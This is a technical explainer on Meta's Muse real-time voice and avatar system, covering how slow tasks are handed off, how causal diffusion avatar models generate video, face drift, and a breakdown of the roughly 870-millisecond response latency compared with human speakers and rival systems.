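Searching for hotels can take minutes, but a voice model has to produce its next slice of speech within a fraction of a second. Developers therefore usually give slow tasks to a separate model. The voice model writes the request as an instruction, such as "find hotel, Lisbon, two nights, near the river", and other software passes it to a slower model that can browse and use tools. Meanwhile, the voice model says something like "I'll look into it" and continues the conversation. When the slower model finishes, its result enters the voice model's input as text.

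Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić (2024) built a system of this type at Google DeepMind and described it in *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow*. Its Talker converses with the user, its Reasoner plans and calls tools, and the two share a memory. The Talker normally answers from what is currently in memory, so it can reply at once but may rely on outdated information about what the user wants. In the paper's sleep-coaching example, the Talker waits for the Reasoner when the user needs a full plan, because a quick answer would be poor.

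The system also has to choose when to deliver a result. Google's Live API lets developers choose whether the model interrupts itself to report the result, waits until it has finished speaking, or says nothing and uses the information later. A flight cancellation justifies an interruption, but a list of hotels can wait until the user has finished describing the hotel they want.

Meta's announcement doesn't explain how Muse Realtime Voice hands over a task or which model receives it. Muse runs in Meta's cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app, so a task need not depend on the call staying open. Meta also promotes Muse Wonder for such tasks, citing Active Memory, for keeping track of what matters to the user, and Active Focus, for persisting with a goal. A spoken request probably goes to the same place as a typed one, but that is an inference from the product's design.

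Corrections are hard for any system that splits work between a voice model and a slower model. If the user says "actually, make it three nights" after the voice model has handed over a booking, the change has to reach the slower model before it books anything. Otherwise, the voice model may acknowledge the correction while the slower model continues with the old instruction.

Approvals, which Muse requests before it sends an email or buys something, are riskier still. In writing, a "yes" follows the question it answers, but in speech a user may murmur "yeah" while Muse is still describing a flight and hasn't mentioned the price. A system that mistakes the murmur for consent could buy the ticket. A button on the screen would avoid the problem, but people on a walk would have to take out their phones. Meta's announcement doesn't specify whether a spoken "yes" is enough.

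### What early users reported

Several comments that 智东西 gathered from X concern turn-taking. One user posted a conversation with a character called Donna, who was explaining the voice feature when the user interrupted to ask which button started it. Donna replied that there was no need to apologize and went on to explain. The user said the exchange still felt natural. Another user wrote that Muse did not seem to mistake random noise for the user repeating what it had just said, an error that poor echo cancellation tends to cause.

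A third user, who used the feature every day and sometimes for more than an hour at a time, complained that Muse often repeated itself after an interruption and sometimes cut in before the user had finished a sentence. This complaint may concern an earlier version, because 智东西 published its story about twelve and a half hours after Meta's announcement, and a daily user must have had access before the public release.

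These anecdotes can't show how common either experience is. The heavy user's account still deserves some attention, because faults in turn-taking are easier to notice over hours of conversation than in a short clip.

The repetition could have several causes. The system may cut its record of the reply too early, as in the Luigi's example, and lose track of what the user has already heard. It may treat the interruption as a new request and answer the original question again from the beginning. It may stop for a noise, detect that nobody has interrupted, and restart the sentence. In a long call, it may also lose the record of what it has said if it drops or summarizes older frames to save space, since an hour of conversation at Moshi's rate is 45,000 frames.

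An endpointing threshold that is too low would explain why the system cuts in, especially when a user pauses to think. A poor mobile connection could have the same effect, since the detector may treat missing audio as silence. Aggressive noise removal could also cause it by erasing the quiet end of a phrase along with the background noise, which would explain both the good handling of noise and the bad timing. A full-duplex model could also generate an "mm-hm" of acknowledgment that the user takes for an interruption. Telling these causes apart would require a recording of both sides of the call with the timing intact, but the user's complaint was a written comment.

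## How Muse Realtime Avatar animates a character

Muse Realtime Avatar outputs vertical video of 448×768 pixels at 25 frames per second, according to Meta figures reported by IT之家. The model generates facial expressions, lip movements and gestures from the same stream of data as the voice. Meta also promises listening reactions, which the model has to animate when there is no reply to speak.

Neither IT之家 nor 智东西 says what type of model Muse Realtime Avatar is, how Meta trained it or whether it is connected to Muse Video, a video generator that Meta previewed in July 2026. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups and companies described avatar systems of similar speed, most of them diffusion models adapted to generate video in order. These systems show how a model can produce a stream like Muse's, though Meta may have solved some of the problems differently.

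### From a picture and speech tokens to video

Suppose a user has chosen a fox in a raincoat as the character, and Muse is about to say, "Yes, you're booked for seven." In a typical design, the system would go through these steps:

1. At the start of the call, an encoder converts the picture of the fox into a compact set of numbers.
2. Muse Realtime Voice generates the speech tokens for the first slice of the answer. They go both to the decoder that makes the sound and to the avatar model.
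3. The avatar model generates the next few frames in compressed form, using the fox's picture, the speech tokens and the frames before them.
4. Another decoder expands the result into pixels.
5. A server compresses the frames again as ordinary video and sends them to the phone with the sound. Time stamps tell the phone which sound belongs to which frame.

The second step is based on press accounts of Muse, and the others are common practice. *Avatar inference at scale*, an engineering post by the avatar video company HeyGen, lists similar inputs: a reference image or video, the driving audio, and optionally text or a description of the scene. Muse uses speech tokens instead of driving audio.

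Write r for the character's picture, aₜ for the speech tokens at step t, and vₜ for the video covering the same slice of time. Then

P(v | a, r) = ∏ₜ P(vₜ | v₁ … vₜ₋₁, a₁ … aₜ, r)

This is the formula for autoregressive speech with a picture as the fixed condition. The avatar model has to wait for the speech tokens before it can generate the video, but the voice model can run ahead because the speech tokens don't depend on the video.

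At 25 frames per second, the system must output a frame every 40 milliseconds. Each frame has 448 × 768 = 344,064 pixels, so the stream carries about 8.6 million pixels per second, each with a red, a green and a blue value. A frame can take longer than 40 milliseconds to pass through the system, for example 200, as long as another one comes out every 40.

At 25 frames per second, two video frames last exactly 80 milliseconds, the usual length of a speech step, as in Moshi and Muse Voice Transcribe. This is only weak evidence that Muse Realtime Voice uses the same step, because 25 frames per second is also a standard television rate.

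### One stream for the sound and the picture

Most avatar systems start from finished audio. LLIA, from researchers at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, runs the audio through a speech-analysis model called wav2vec 2.0 and uses the result to drive the face, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Real-time Virtual Humans*. This approach would add delay in a voice agent that already generates speech tokens. The system would turn the tokens into a waveform, and a second network would then analyze the waveform to recover much of what the tokens already contained.

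With shared tokens, the avatar model can start animating the fox's mouth while the decoder is still producing the sound. The sound and picture can then be aligned by counting speech steps and frames. For example, the tenth speech step covers the time from 720 to 800 milliseconds, as do the 19th and 20th frames together. If the sound and picture instead ran on separate clocks and one was 0.1% fast, they would be 0.6 seconds apart after ten minutes. Viewers notice much smaller errors than that, with the International Telecommunication Union's recommendation on broadcast timing putting the threshold at about 45 milliseconds when the sound is early and 125 when it is late.

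Even with shared tokens, a phone on a poor connection may receive the sound on time and the picture late. *Voice agents with Realtime Video* (Primas, 2026), a talk by the chief technology officer of the avatar company LemonSlice, therefore covers both the model and the software around it that keeps everything synchronized.

The benefit for expression is less certain. The decoder makes the sound from the tokens, so the tokens contain nearly all the information about delivery that the sound does. But a network that analyzes the finished sound can also detect a reassuring tone. Starting from the tokens mainly saves computation, which is most useful if the avatar model is small.

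Gestures also depend on meaning. If Muse says, "The Oak is full, but Luigi's has a table," the fox might look sorry, then brighten. The tone may convey part of this, but the words make it much clearer. If the stream included text tokens, the avatar model could use both the tone and the words. IT之家's phrase "the same data stream" could describe such a stream, but 智东西 mentions only speech tokens.

Other researchers have linked speech and video even more closely. *X-Streamer* (2025) describes a system that animates a single portrait for open-ended video calls. Its Thinker processes what the user says and does, and its Actor uses the Thinker's internal state to generate text, speech tokens and video together, so the video can reflect information that isn't in the audio. Stony Brook University's *New AI Model Brings Talking Avatars to Life* (2025) presents AV-Flow, which generates speech and a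 3D face from text, as joint work with Meta. AV-Flow's two networks run side by side and exchange information, which helps a raised eyebrow coincide with a rise in pitch. Muse, as press accounts describe it, is closer to Zhao and colleagues' TokTalk, where a voice model's tokens drive the face.

Lips often move before the sound they produce. A person saying "booked" closes their lips before the "b" is audible, so a model with no speech tokens beyond the current frame would close the fox's mouth too late. MoCha, a 30-billion-parameter model from researchers at Meta and the University of Waterloo, solves this by giving each frame access to a short window of audio that extends slightly before and after it, according to The Decoder. The short window suits lip movements, which depend on the immediate sounds, while body language follows longer patterns. A live system can also look ahead if it delays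 playback. Waiting for one extra speech step delays the start of a reply by 80 milliseconds, but adds no further delay if the voice model stays ahead.

Listening requires different information, because Muse has no words of its own to animate. LLIA labels the character as speaking, listening or idle, and changes its behavior when the label changes. A "listening" label would be enough to make the fox blink and nod, but the fox would nod the same way at good news and bad. AV-Flow can respond to the user's voice and face during a conversation. Meta does not mention a camera in its announcement, so Muse's reactions probably depend on the user's voice.

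### Generating the frames in time

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in repeated steps until a picture remains. HeyGen trains its models with a version of this method called flow matching. During training, the developer mixes a real picture x with noise ε in some proportion s between 0 and 1:

xₛ = (1 − s) × x + s × ε

The network learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the picture to the noise. To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise and moves in the opposite direction. For example, if a pixel's correct brightness is 0.8 and its starting noise is −0.4, the direction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Subtracting that from −0.4 gives 0.8 in one step.

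In practice, one step is rarely enough. At the start, the network has only noise to work from, and the fox's mouth could be open or closed, so it predicts an average of the two, which looks like a blurred, half-open mouth. Over many small steps, the mouth becomes clearly open or closed. An ordinary diffusion model may take 50 steps and runs the whole network at each one, which is far too slow for a live call.

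A live avatar model also has to be causal, which means that each frame depends only on earlier frames and the speech already available. The voice model is still producing the sentence while the avatar speaks, and the user may interrupt before it finishes. This rules out the usual method of generating all the frames of a clip together, as MoCha does for five-second clips, because earlier frames can then depend on later ones.

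In *TalkingMachines*, Low and Wang (2025) describe how they made such a model at Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company. They adapted an existing image-to-video model into an 18-billion-parameter avatar model driven by audio, then used it as the teacher for a causal model, the student. The teacher could use the whole clip, including later frames, but the student had to match its results using only the past. The student therefore learned from examples in which a turn of the head, for instance, was already moving toward the right place.

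This kind of training, called distillation, also reduces the number of steps. The student learns to turn noise into a picture in a few large steps, with a result close to what its teacher produces in many. *Live Avatar*, by Huang, Guo and colleagues at Alibaba and several universities, describes a 14-billion-parameter avatar model that takes four steps, which cuts the work by more than 90% compared with 50. LLIA's developers used a related method, consistency training, which teaches a network to reach the same final picture from any point on the path from noise to picture. These methods should work better for avatars than for general video, because the previous frames and the speech already determine most of an avatar's next frame.

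Working on compressed video saves more time. A typical video encoder reduces the height and width eightfold, merges four frames into one block and keeps 16 numbers for each remaining position. It would reduce four frames of Muse's size from about 4.1 million color values to 56 × 96 × 16 = 86,016 numbers, one forty-eighth as many. But each block lasts 160 milliseconds, and the system can't show any of it until the model has generated the whole block. Merging fewer frames would shorten that wait but increase the computation.

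Causal models can also store their intermediate results for earlier blocks, so they don't have to recalculate them to keep each new block consistent with the previous ones. LemonSlice's *Introducing Lemon Slice-2* (2025) credits this kind of caching, together with a more efficient attention mechanism, for the model's fast responses. If the network groups the compressed positions two by two, each block becomes 28 × 48 = 1,344 tokens, which adds up to 8,400 per second and more than 30 million in an hour. The cache can't hold them all, so developers often keep only the last few seconds and the reference picture. If the fox put down an umbrella a minute ago, the model may have no record of the umbrella.

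Finally, developers can divide the work among several processors. Huang and colleagues ran different denoising steps on different graphics processors (GPUs), so one block could be in its last step while the next was in its third. Low and Wang ran the decoder that makes the pixels on a separate device from the main network.

| System | Speed | Hardware | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLIA, 384×384 pixels | 78 frames per second | Nvidia RTX 4090D | Quantum Zeitgeist |
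| LLIA, 512×512 pixels | 45 frames per second | Nvidia RTX 4090D | Quantum Zeitgeist |
| Live Avatar | 45 frames per second | Five Nvidia H800s | Huang and colleagues |
| Lemon Slice-2 | 20 frames per second | One GPU | LemonSlice |
| X-Streamer | Real time | Two Nvidia A100s | *X-Streamer* |

At its larger frame size, LLIA produces 11.8 million pixels per second on an RTX 4090D, a graphics card for gaming PCs. Muse's stream has 8.6 million, so its video format isn't especially demanding by the standards of 2025. But speed is a poor measure of how natural the movement looks, and LLIA animates a portrait, while Muse's characters also gesture.

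The larger models would be expensive to offer to the public. Live Avatar generates 45 frames per second on five GPUs, so a call at 25 frames per second would use about 2.8 GPUs, and ten thousand simultaneous calls would use nearly 28,000. Lemon Slice-2, which has 20 billion parameters, would need 12,500 for the same number of calls. These figures are rough because the systems don't all produce the same size of picture, but Meta still has a strong reason to use a smaller or more efficient model. IT之家 reports neither the size of Muse Realtime Avatar nor the hardware it runs on.

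An avatar model can generate frames quickly and still be slow to start. LLIA takes 140 milliseconds to produce its first video at the smaller size and 215 at the larger one. LemonSlice reports an average of 471 milliseconds for a later model, LemonSlice 2.1 Flash, measured from when the first piece of audio arrives. Those figures cover only the avatar model, whereas Meta's 870 milliseconds for Muse covers the whole response.

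### Why the face can drift

When a model generates video in order, errors in earlier blocks carry into later ones and can accumulate. If each 160-millisecond block were 0.1% brighter than the last, nobody would see the difference between neighboring blocks, but after a minute, or 375 blocks, the picture would be 45% brighter. The color of the fox's fur, the distance between its eyes or the shape of its ears can also change gradually in this way. Engineers call this drift, and over a long call it can make the character look like a different one.

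Training contributes to the problem. A model normally learns to continue real video, which has no such errors. In a call, it has to continue its own video, whose small faults may be unlike anything in its training data. It then handles them badly and adds larger faults.

One remedy is to have the model generate a sequence from its own earlier frames during training, then correct the result. Huang and colleagues used this method for Live Avatar. They also keep a reference image in the cache and readjust the character's appearance to match it throughout the call. They report that the system can stream for more than 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours.

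The reference image has to influence the video enough to preserve the character, but with too much influence, the model may keep copying the pose in the picture, so that the fox repeatedly returns to the same tilt of the head. To prevent this, *LongCat Video Avatar*, a model from Meituan, limits how the network uses the reference. It also addresses a cause of drift unrelated to the character. Some systems make long videos by decoding one section into pixels and then encoding its last frames again as the start of the next. Each round of decoding and re-encoding loses a little detail, much like repeatedly saving a photo as a JPEG. LongCat avoids these extra conversions by joining the sections in compressed form.

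Low and Wang say their model can stream indefinitely without accumulating errors, and LemonSlice makes the same claim for Lemon Slice-2. A developer could also hide corrections between Muse's answers, for example by gradually returning the fox to its original pose and colors.

There is little evidence on drift in Muse. 智东西 describes a heavy user's long calls, and that user did not complain about a changing face. But the user may have talked without the picture for much of the time, and people may miss a gradual change in a cartoon that they would notice in a human face.

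### Muse Video as a possible starting point

Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (July 7, 2026) presented the first media generation models from Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta released Muse Image, which makes and edits still pictures, and previewed Muse Video, which generates video with its own sound. The two models share a pretraining base, the product of a long first stage of training on general data.

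Muse Video would be a sensible starting point for Muse Realtime Avatar. A general video model has already learned how fur moves and how a raincoat folds, and Low and Wang have shown how to turn such a model into a live avatar. To build on it, Meta would have had to replace Muse Video's generated sound with speech tokens from Muse Realtime Voice, make the model causal and reduce its number of steps.

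That route is plausible, but Meta could also have trained a smaller model specifically on talking characters, or built on its earlier research, such as MoCha and AV-Flow. The shared name doesn't indicate which it did, because the lab uses it for many of its models. Neither Chinese account connects Muse Video with the avatar.

### Generated video and 3D models

Meta's Codec Avatars Lab has worked on another kind of animated character since 2015, according to Meta's *Codec Avatars*. It develops lifelike 3D doubles of people, mainly so that people in different places can meet in virtual reality. Michael Abrash, then the chief scientist of Meta's Reality Labs division, explained in Meta's *Building the Future with Michael Abrash and Andrew “Boz” Bosworth* that an encoder turns data from the headset's sensors into a compact description of the wearer's current state, and a decoder at the other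 end expands this description into the avatar.

Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced most of that sensor data with sound in *Audio Driven Real-Time Facial Animation for Social Telepresence*, presented at the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH Asia. Their encoder turns a person's speech into a sequence of facial expression codes, which a decoder turns into a photorealistic 3D face. They solved some of the same problems as the makers of video avatars in similar ways, by designing the network to work without future audio and distilling a diffusion model from many steps to one. The system needs less than 15 milliseconds of GPU time, and they report that it is 100 to 1,000 times as fast as earlier methods that weren't designed for live use.

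It can be so fast because it generates much less data. An expression might take a few hundred numbers, while even a compressed block of Muse's video would take tens of thousands. The 3D model already contains the shape of the face, so the face can't gradually turn into someone else's, however long the call lasts. A headset can also show the model from any angle, as virtual reality requires.

The drawback is that someone has to make the 3D model first. A developer can build one system for human faces, which all have two eyes and a jaw in roughly the same places, but a talking octopus needs its own model with parts that move believably. Software can automate some of this work. A video model, by contrast, needs only a picture, and it can animate the octopus's arms, hat and shadow without separate instructions for each.

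Muse's range of characters therefore suggests generated video, and so does the format. A phone drawing a 3D model could use its screen's full resolution and wouldn't need to stream video at 448×768. But a server could draw a 3D character and stream the result, so the format alone doesn't rule out a 3D model.

### Creating a character

Muse's default character is a cartoon named Jolly. IT之家 reports that users can replace it with a person, an animal or another kind of character, and 智东西 reports that they can also create their own. The characters that Meta's executives showed were a white puppy and a man in Roman dress.

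The press accounts don't explain how Muse turns a user's idea into a character. One likely method is for Muse Image to make a still picture, which Muse Realtime Avatar then animates. Meta says Muse Image can follow instructions, make precise edits and combine several reference pictures. That would let a user ask for a fox, add a raincoat and then change only the coat's color.

The video model has to generate many details that a single picture doesn't show. If the fox's mouth is closed in the picture, the model may give it different teeth in different calls. HeyGen's system accepts a reference video as well as an image, and a video can show some of these details. Characters without ordinary faces are even harder to animate. A picture of a teapot doesn't show whether the lid or the spout should move with the words, and neither movement would help a viewer who reads lips.

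Users can also make their characters dance. Tom's Guide's *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now* reports that they can share the result in Instagram Stories, and IT之家 also lists Facebook and WhatsApp. Because a dance is a finished clip, Meta doesn't need to generate each frame within 40 milliseconds and could use a slower, better model than the one for calls. Neither report identifies the model used.

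### Picture quality and criticism

Researchers have automatic tests for talking faces. One uses a network trained on videos of people to judge how well the mouth matches the sound. Another uses face-recognition software to check each frame against the reference picture, to make sure the person still looks the same. Both are much less reliable for a character such as a fox, and neither measures whether a smile suits the sentence. A useful test of Muse's characters would need people to watch whole conversations, including some long ones.

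Meta does not report such a test in its November announcement, and the Chinese accounts don't mention one. The early comments that 智东西 gathered were generally favorable about how well the voice matched the picture, but a short social media clip wouldn't reveal drift.

Many phone screens are 1,080 pixels or more across, so in full-screen mode each pixel of Muse's video covers an area more than two screen pixels wide and two high. At that resolution, fine hair and small text would look soft. A cartoon with bold outlines and large areas of color is less affected, and viewers are also more forgiving of a cartoon's lip movements than of a realistic human's. Jolly's cartoon style therefore suits the technology, though Meta may not have chosen it for that reason.

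That style has also drawn criticism. Fear (2026), in *Meta’s new AI avatar feels like a distraction from the bigger picture*, an article for the design magazine Creative Bloq, complained of feeling "infantilised" by the avatar and contrasted its cuteness with Meta's talk of superintelligence. The article appeared on September 25, two days after the Connect keynote and six weeks before the release, so it criticizes how Meta presented the character, not how well the animation works in a call. Better lip movements or a higher resolution wouldn't address that criticism. Users who share Fear's dislike can choose another character or turn the picture off, but Jolly is the default.

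## How fast Muse Voice responds

Muse produces the first sound and picture of its reply about 870 milliseconds after the user stops talking, according to a Meta figure in IT之家's story on the release. In its November announcement, Meta gives no number and says only that users will "hear responses right away".

### What the figure covers

IT之家 calls the figure approximate and doesn't specify whether it is an average, a median or a best case. These can differ a lot. If nine replies out of ten start after 700 milliseconds and the tenth after 2,400, the median is 700 milliseconds and the average is (9 × 700 + 2,400) ÷ 10 = 870 milliseconds. The user will probably remember the slow reply, but a system that took exactly 870 milliseconds every time would have the same average. Engineers therefore often also report the 95th percentile, the delay that only one reply in 20 exceeds.

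The response time also depends on where Meta measured it. In IT之家's Chinese report, the interval ends when the user *receives* (收到) the first audio and video. Read literally, that means Meta timed the reply on the user's device and included the trip over the internet. But a journalist could easily have chosen that verb without intending that meaning, and developers often time their systems inside a data center, where they control the conditions.

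Response time also depends on how busy the servers are. According to Alibaba's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, Qwen3-Omni produces its first packet of sound in 234 milliseconds when handling one request at a time: 72 to prepare the input, 88 for the Thinker's first token, 57 for the Talker's first token and 17 to complete the speech tokens and turn them into sound. With four simultaneous requests the total rises to 728 milliseconds, and with six to 1,172. So 870 milliseconds could be a good result on a busy server or a mediocre one on an idle server, and IT之家 doesn't describe the hardware or the load.

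### Where the time goes

For a reply with a picture, the response latency L is roughly

L = E + T + max(S, V) + N

E is the time endpointing takes. T is the time from the end of endpointing until the voice model produces its first speech tokens. S is the time to turn those tokens into sound, and V is the time to turn them into the first chunk of video. N is the network delay in both directions plus the buffering on the phone. The formula takes the larger of S and V because both jobs start from the same tokens and run in parallel. It also assumes the app holds back the sound until the matching picture is ready.

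Here is one budget that adds up to Meta's total. Only the total comes from Meta, and the parts are an illustration.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Endpointing (E) | 300 ms |
| First speech tokens (T) | 180 ms |
| First video chunk (V), with the first sound (S, 30 ms) ready in the meantime | 240 ms |
| Network and buffering (N) | 150 ms |
| Total | 870 ms |

Endpointing is the largest part of this delay. A developer can shorten it by having the system answer sooner after the user goes quiet, but the system will then interrupt users more often. One heavy user quoted by 智东西 has already complained about interruptions.

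The time to the first speech tokens does not have to depend on how long the user has talked. At Moshi's rate, a 20-second request is 250 frames. A model that processes each frame as it arrives has only the last one or two left when the user stops, while a model that waits until the user stops has to process all 250 before it can answer.

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a signal needs at least 20 milliseconds to cover the 4,000 kilometers between New York and California, and at least another 20 to return. Mobile networks add more delay. The phone also keeps a small reserve of sound and video so that a late packet doesn't cause a gap, and this delays playback by the length of the reserve. Wireless earbuds can easily add another 100 milliseconds, which a measurement taken inside the phone would miss.

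In a voice-only call, the budget includes 30 milliseconds for sound instead of 240 for video, so the total falls to 660. Muse may therefore respond faster with the picture turned off, but IT之家 gives no separate figure for voice-only calls. An app could also play the sound immediately and show the video when it is ready. In this budget, the lips would then trail the voice by 210 milliseconds, more than four times the 45 milliseconds at which viewers begin to notice that sound is early.

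### Overlapping the stages

The budget already contains one overlap, between sound and picture. A developer can add another by letting the models start on a reply before the system confirms that the user has finished. Suppose they start after 100 milliseconds of silence instead of 300. The first speech tokens are ready at 280 milliseconds and the first video at 520. By then the system has confirmed the end of the turn, at 300, so it can send the reply immediately. With the network delay, the user waits 670 milliseconds instead of 870. If the user starts talking again at 250 milliseconds, the system discards the unfinished reply, and the wasted computation gets expensive with millions of users.

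A common mistake, according to the software engineering blog tianpan.co (2026), is to generate all the speech before starting on the face. If a voice model generates speech at twice the speed of playback, the face can't start until one second in for a two-second answer, or five seconds in for a ten-second answer. The blog recommends feeding speech to the software that draws the face while the synthesizer is still producing it, so that a long answer starts as quickly as a short one. Muse's shared speech tokens suit this design, since the avatar model can start as soon as it has enough tokens for a chunk.

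### The length of the first video chunk

The number of speech tokens the avatar model needs depends on the length of the video chunk. The budget above assumes a chunk of 160 milliseconds, or four frames at Muse's 25 frames per second. It also assumes that each step of speech tokens covers 80 milliseconds of audio, so the avatar model needs two steps. The second arrives 40 milliseconds after the first because the voice model in this example runs at twice the speed of playback. Removing the noise then takes 120 milliseconds, expanding the result into pixels takes 50, and compressing the frames to send over the network takes 30. Including the 40-millisecond wait, the total is 240 milliseconds.

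With a longer chunk, the system has to wait for more speech and then process more frames. If the processing time grows in proportion, each additional 80 milliseconds of video costs 40 milliseconds of waiting and 100 of processing:

| First chunk | Frames | Time for the chunk (V) | Total latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 2 | 100 ms | 730 ms |
| 160 ms | 4 | 240 ms | 870 ms |
| 320 ms | 8 | 520 ms | 1,150 ms |
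| 480 ms | 12 | 800 ms | 1,430 ms |

Going from four video frames to 12 delays Muse's first sound by more than half a second, though the eight extra frames last only about a third of a second.

Longer chunks usually make more efficient use of a graphics processor, and a model that generates 12 frames together can make a nod or a turn of the head smoother than one that generates four at a time. The two-frame chunk may not be possible, since many video encoders merge four frames into one block. A sensible compromise is to train the model on several chunk lengths, then start each reply with a short chunk and switch to longer ones.

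Muse's avatar moves while the user is talking, so video is already on its way to the phone when the reply begins. If the phone has buffered 200 milliseconds of the character listening, it must either play those frames first, which delays the reply, or skip them, which may make the head jump. The continuous video also makes the "first video" of a reply harder to define. If the character raises its eyebrows when the user stops talking, that is arguably a response, but a stricter definition would be the first frame in which the mouth moves with the answer.

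### Starting quickly and keeping up

Throughput is how much sound or video the system produces per second once a reply has started. A system can do well on throughput and badly on response latency, or the reverse.

The real-time factor, R, measures throughput as the time needed to generate a stretch of video divided by the length of that video. The avatar model in the example spends 120 milliseconds removing the noise from 160 milliseconds of video, so R = 0.75 for that stage. Other processors can expand and compress the frames while the model works on the next chunk. The system generates video faster than it plays when R is below 1, but the video will eventually freeze if R is above 1.

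How soon it freezes depends on the head start. With B seconds of finished video in hand when playback begins, the supply runs out after

t = B × R ÷ (R − 1)

Suppose a system needs 1.25 seconds to generate each second of video and starts playing as soon as it has one 160-millisecond chunk. The reply would start promptly, but the character would freeze after t = 0.16 × 1.25 ÷ 0.25 = 0.8 seconds, before the end of the first sentence. Buffering more video could prevent the freeze but would delay the reply. For a ten-second answer, the system would need two seconds of video before it started playing, which would take 2.5 seconds to generate.

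tianpan.co gives speeds for two research models that fall on either side of the line for a stream like Muse's. JoyStreamer-Flash generates 16 frames per second on one graphics processor, so a second of video at 25 frames per second would take it 25 ÷ 16 = 1.56 seconds. It would need more hardware or a lower frame rate. MuseTalk, which is unrelated to Meta's Muse in spite of the name, manages more than 30. It saves work by redrawing only part of the picture, around the mouth.

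High throughput doesn't guarantee a quick start. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that LLIA produces a frame every 22 milliseconds but takes 215 milliseconds to produce its first video. Adding processors can widen this difference. If four denoising steps take 30 milliseconds each and each step has its own processor, a finished chunk comes out every 30 milliseconds instead of every 120, but the first chunk still takes 120 milliseconds because it has to go through all four steps.

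The same distinction applies to the language model that composes the answer. *A real time AI video agent with under 1 second of latency*, a 2024 post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, describes this problem with an avatar model called Phoenix-2. Its developers rebuilt the model around Gaussian splatting, which draws a 3D scene as many soft colored blobs, and got more than 70 frames per second on cheaper hardware, but the delays were still too long. The biggest cause was the time the language model took to produce its first token, however fast the rest followed.

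For example, one text model takes 600 milliseconds to produce its first token and then generates 500 tokens per second. Another takes 200 milliseconds and then generates 60 per second. For an opening phrase of eight tokens, the first model takes 614 milliseconds and the second takes 317. People speak only a few words per second, so 60 tokens per second is already far more than a conversation needs, and the first model's higher rate doesn't help the listener.

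In Alibaba's figures, Qwen3-Omni took five times as long to produce its first sound with six simultaneous requests as with one, but its real-time factor rose only from 0.47 to 0.66. At the higher load, users would have waited more than a second for each answer and then heard it without a break.

### Compared with human conversation

Muse's response time of 870 milliseconds is more than four times the average gap of about 200 milliseconds that Stivers and colleagues found in human conversation. Averages in the ten languages they studied ranged from almost no gap in Japanese to about 470 milliseconds in Danish, so Muse is much slower than even the Danish average. The comparison is slightly unfair to Muse because the study covered only yes-or-no questions, which are easy to anticipate and need only a short answer.

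A delay also affects how people understand an answer. Roberts, Francis and Morgan (2006), in *The interaction of inter-turn silence with prosodic cues in listener perceptions of "trouble" in conversation*, played people recorded telephone exchanges in which one speaker made a request and the other agreed after 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds. The longer the gap, the less willing the second speaker seemed, even though the words were the same. Muse's figure lies between the two longer gaps. The study didn't test responses from software, and people may be more forgiving of software than of a friend. But Meta, in its announcement, invites users to speak to Muse as they do "with real people", and those who do may hear a little reluctance when Muse agrees to a request.

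### Compared with other systems

Rival figures are comparable only if they measure the time from when the user stops talking to when the reply begins. LemonSlice's 471 milliseconds covers only the avatar model, so it isn't comparable. Adding the 480 milliseconds that the illustrative budget allows for endpointing and the first speech tokens would bring it to 951 milliseconds, before any network delay. Alibaba's 234 milliseconds isn't comparable either, because it leaves out endpointing and the network.

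In *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), OpenAI did report how quickly its model could respond to speech, which was 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at best. The company's previous voice mode, a cascade, averaged 2.8 seconds with one text model and 5.4 with a stronger one.

| Who or what responds | Delay after the user finishes | Form of the reply | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 170 ms | Sound | Roy and colleagues |
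| People, ten languages | About 200 ms | Speech or gesture | Stivers and colleagues |
| Moshi | 270 ms | Sound | Roy and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 320 ms | Sound | OpenAI |
| Muse | About 870 ms | Sound and picture | Meta, via IT之家 |
| Phoenix-2 agent | Under 1,000 ms | Sound and picture | Its makers |
| Gemini Live | 1,300 ms | Sound | Roy and colleagues |

The fastest systems in the table produce only sound, and two of them, Moshi and PersonaPlex, also tend to start talking when the user has only paused. Researchers can run both on their own machines but have to reach Gemini Live over the internet, which accounts for some of its delay. The Phoenix-2 agent is the closest match to Muse because it also shows a face. Its makers got its response time below a second two years before Meta released Muse Voice, so Muse's speed is respectable for an avatar but not a breakthrough. However, Muse generates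 its characters as video, which generally takes far more computation than rendering a prepared 3D model of one person.

All the rival figures date from 2024 to early 2026. OpenAI, Google and the avatar companies may have improved on them since, so the table can't show how Muse ranks among products available at the end of 2026.

### The Verge's test

Jay Peters of The Verge tried Muse Voice briefly in November 2026 and found that Muse usually replied quickly but occasionally paused, and that the avatar felt "a little uncanny". One would expect this pattern of replies from a system whose typical delay is well under a second but whose slowest replies take much longer, as in the example of the nine fast replies and the slow one. The pauses could have come from the network, a busy server, uncertain endpointing or a question that required Muse to look something up, but a user can't tell these causes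 apart by ear.

Timing may also have contributed to the uncanny impression. The character is silent on screen for the 870 milliseconds before a reply, when a person would breathe in, look away or start to nod. If the character only keeps its attentive listening face and then abruptly starts talking, the gap may seem stranger than the same silence on a telephone. The character's appearance and lip movements could equally explain the impression.

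Measuring response times independently wouldn't be difficult. A tester could film the screen with a second phone while asking 50 short questions, then measure how long after each question the voice starts and the avatar's mouth begins to move. At 60 frames per second, the video would be accurate to about 17 milliseconds. Repeating the test with the picture turned off would show how much delay the avatar adds, and repeating it on Wi-Fi and on a mobile connection would show the effect of the network. Some questions should include a pause in the middle, because a system that responds too soon after a silence can still score very well on questions without one.

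### Requests that need a search or a tool

The 870 milliseconds are the time to the first sound of a reply, which may come well before the answer. If a user asks, "Is there a table at Luigi's at seven?", Muse uses a browser built into its virtual machine, as Axios reported, and may have to open the restaurant's site, choose a date and read the result. Suppose each page takes two seconds to load and the model needs another 1.5 seconds to read it and decide what to click. Three pages would take 10.5 seconds. Muse could say "Let me check" after 870 milliseconds, but the user would wait more than 11 seconds for the answer.

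A test that stops timing at the first sound would give Muse the same score for this question as for "What's the capital of Peru?" A developer could improve the score by having the system begin every reply with "Okay, so". A better test for an agent would record both the time to the first sound and the time to the first useful piece of information.

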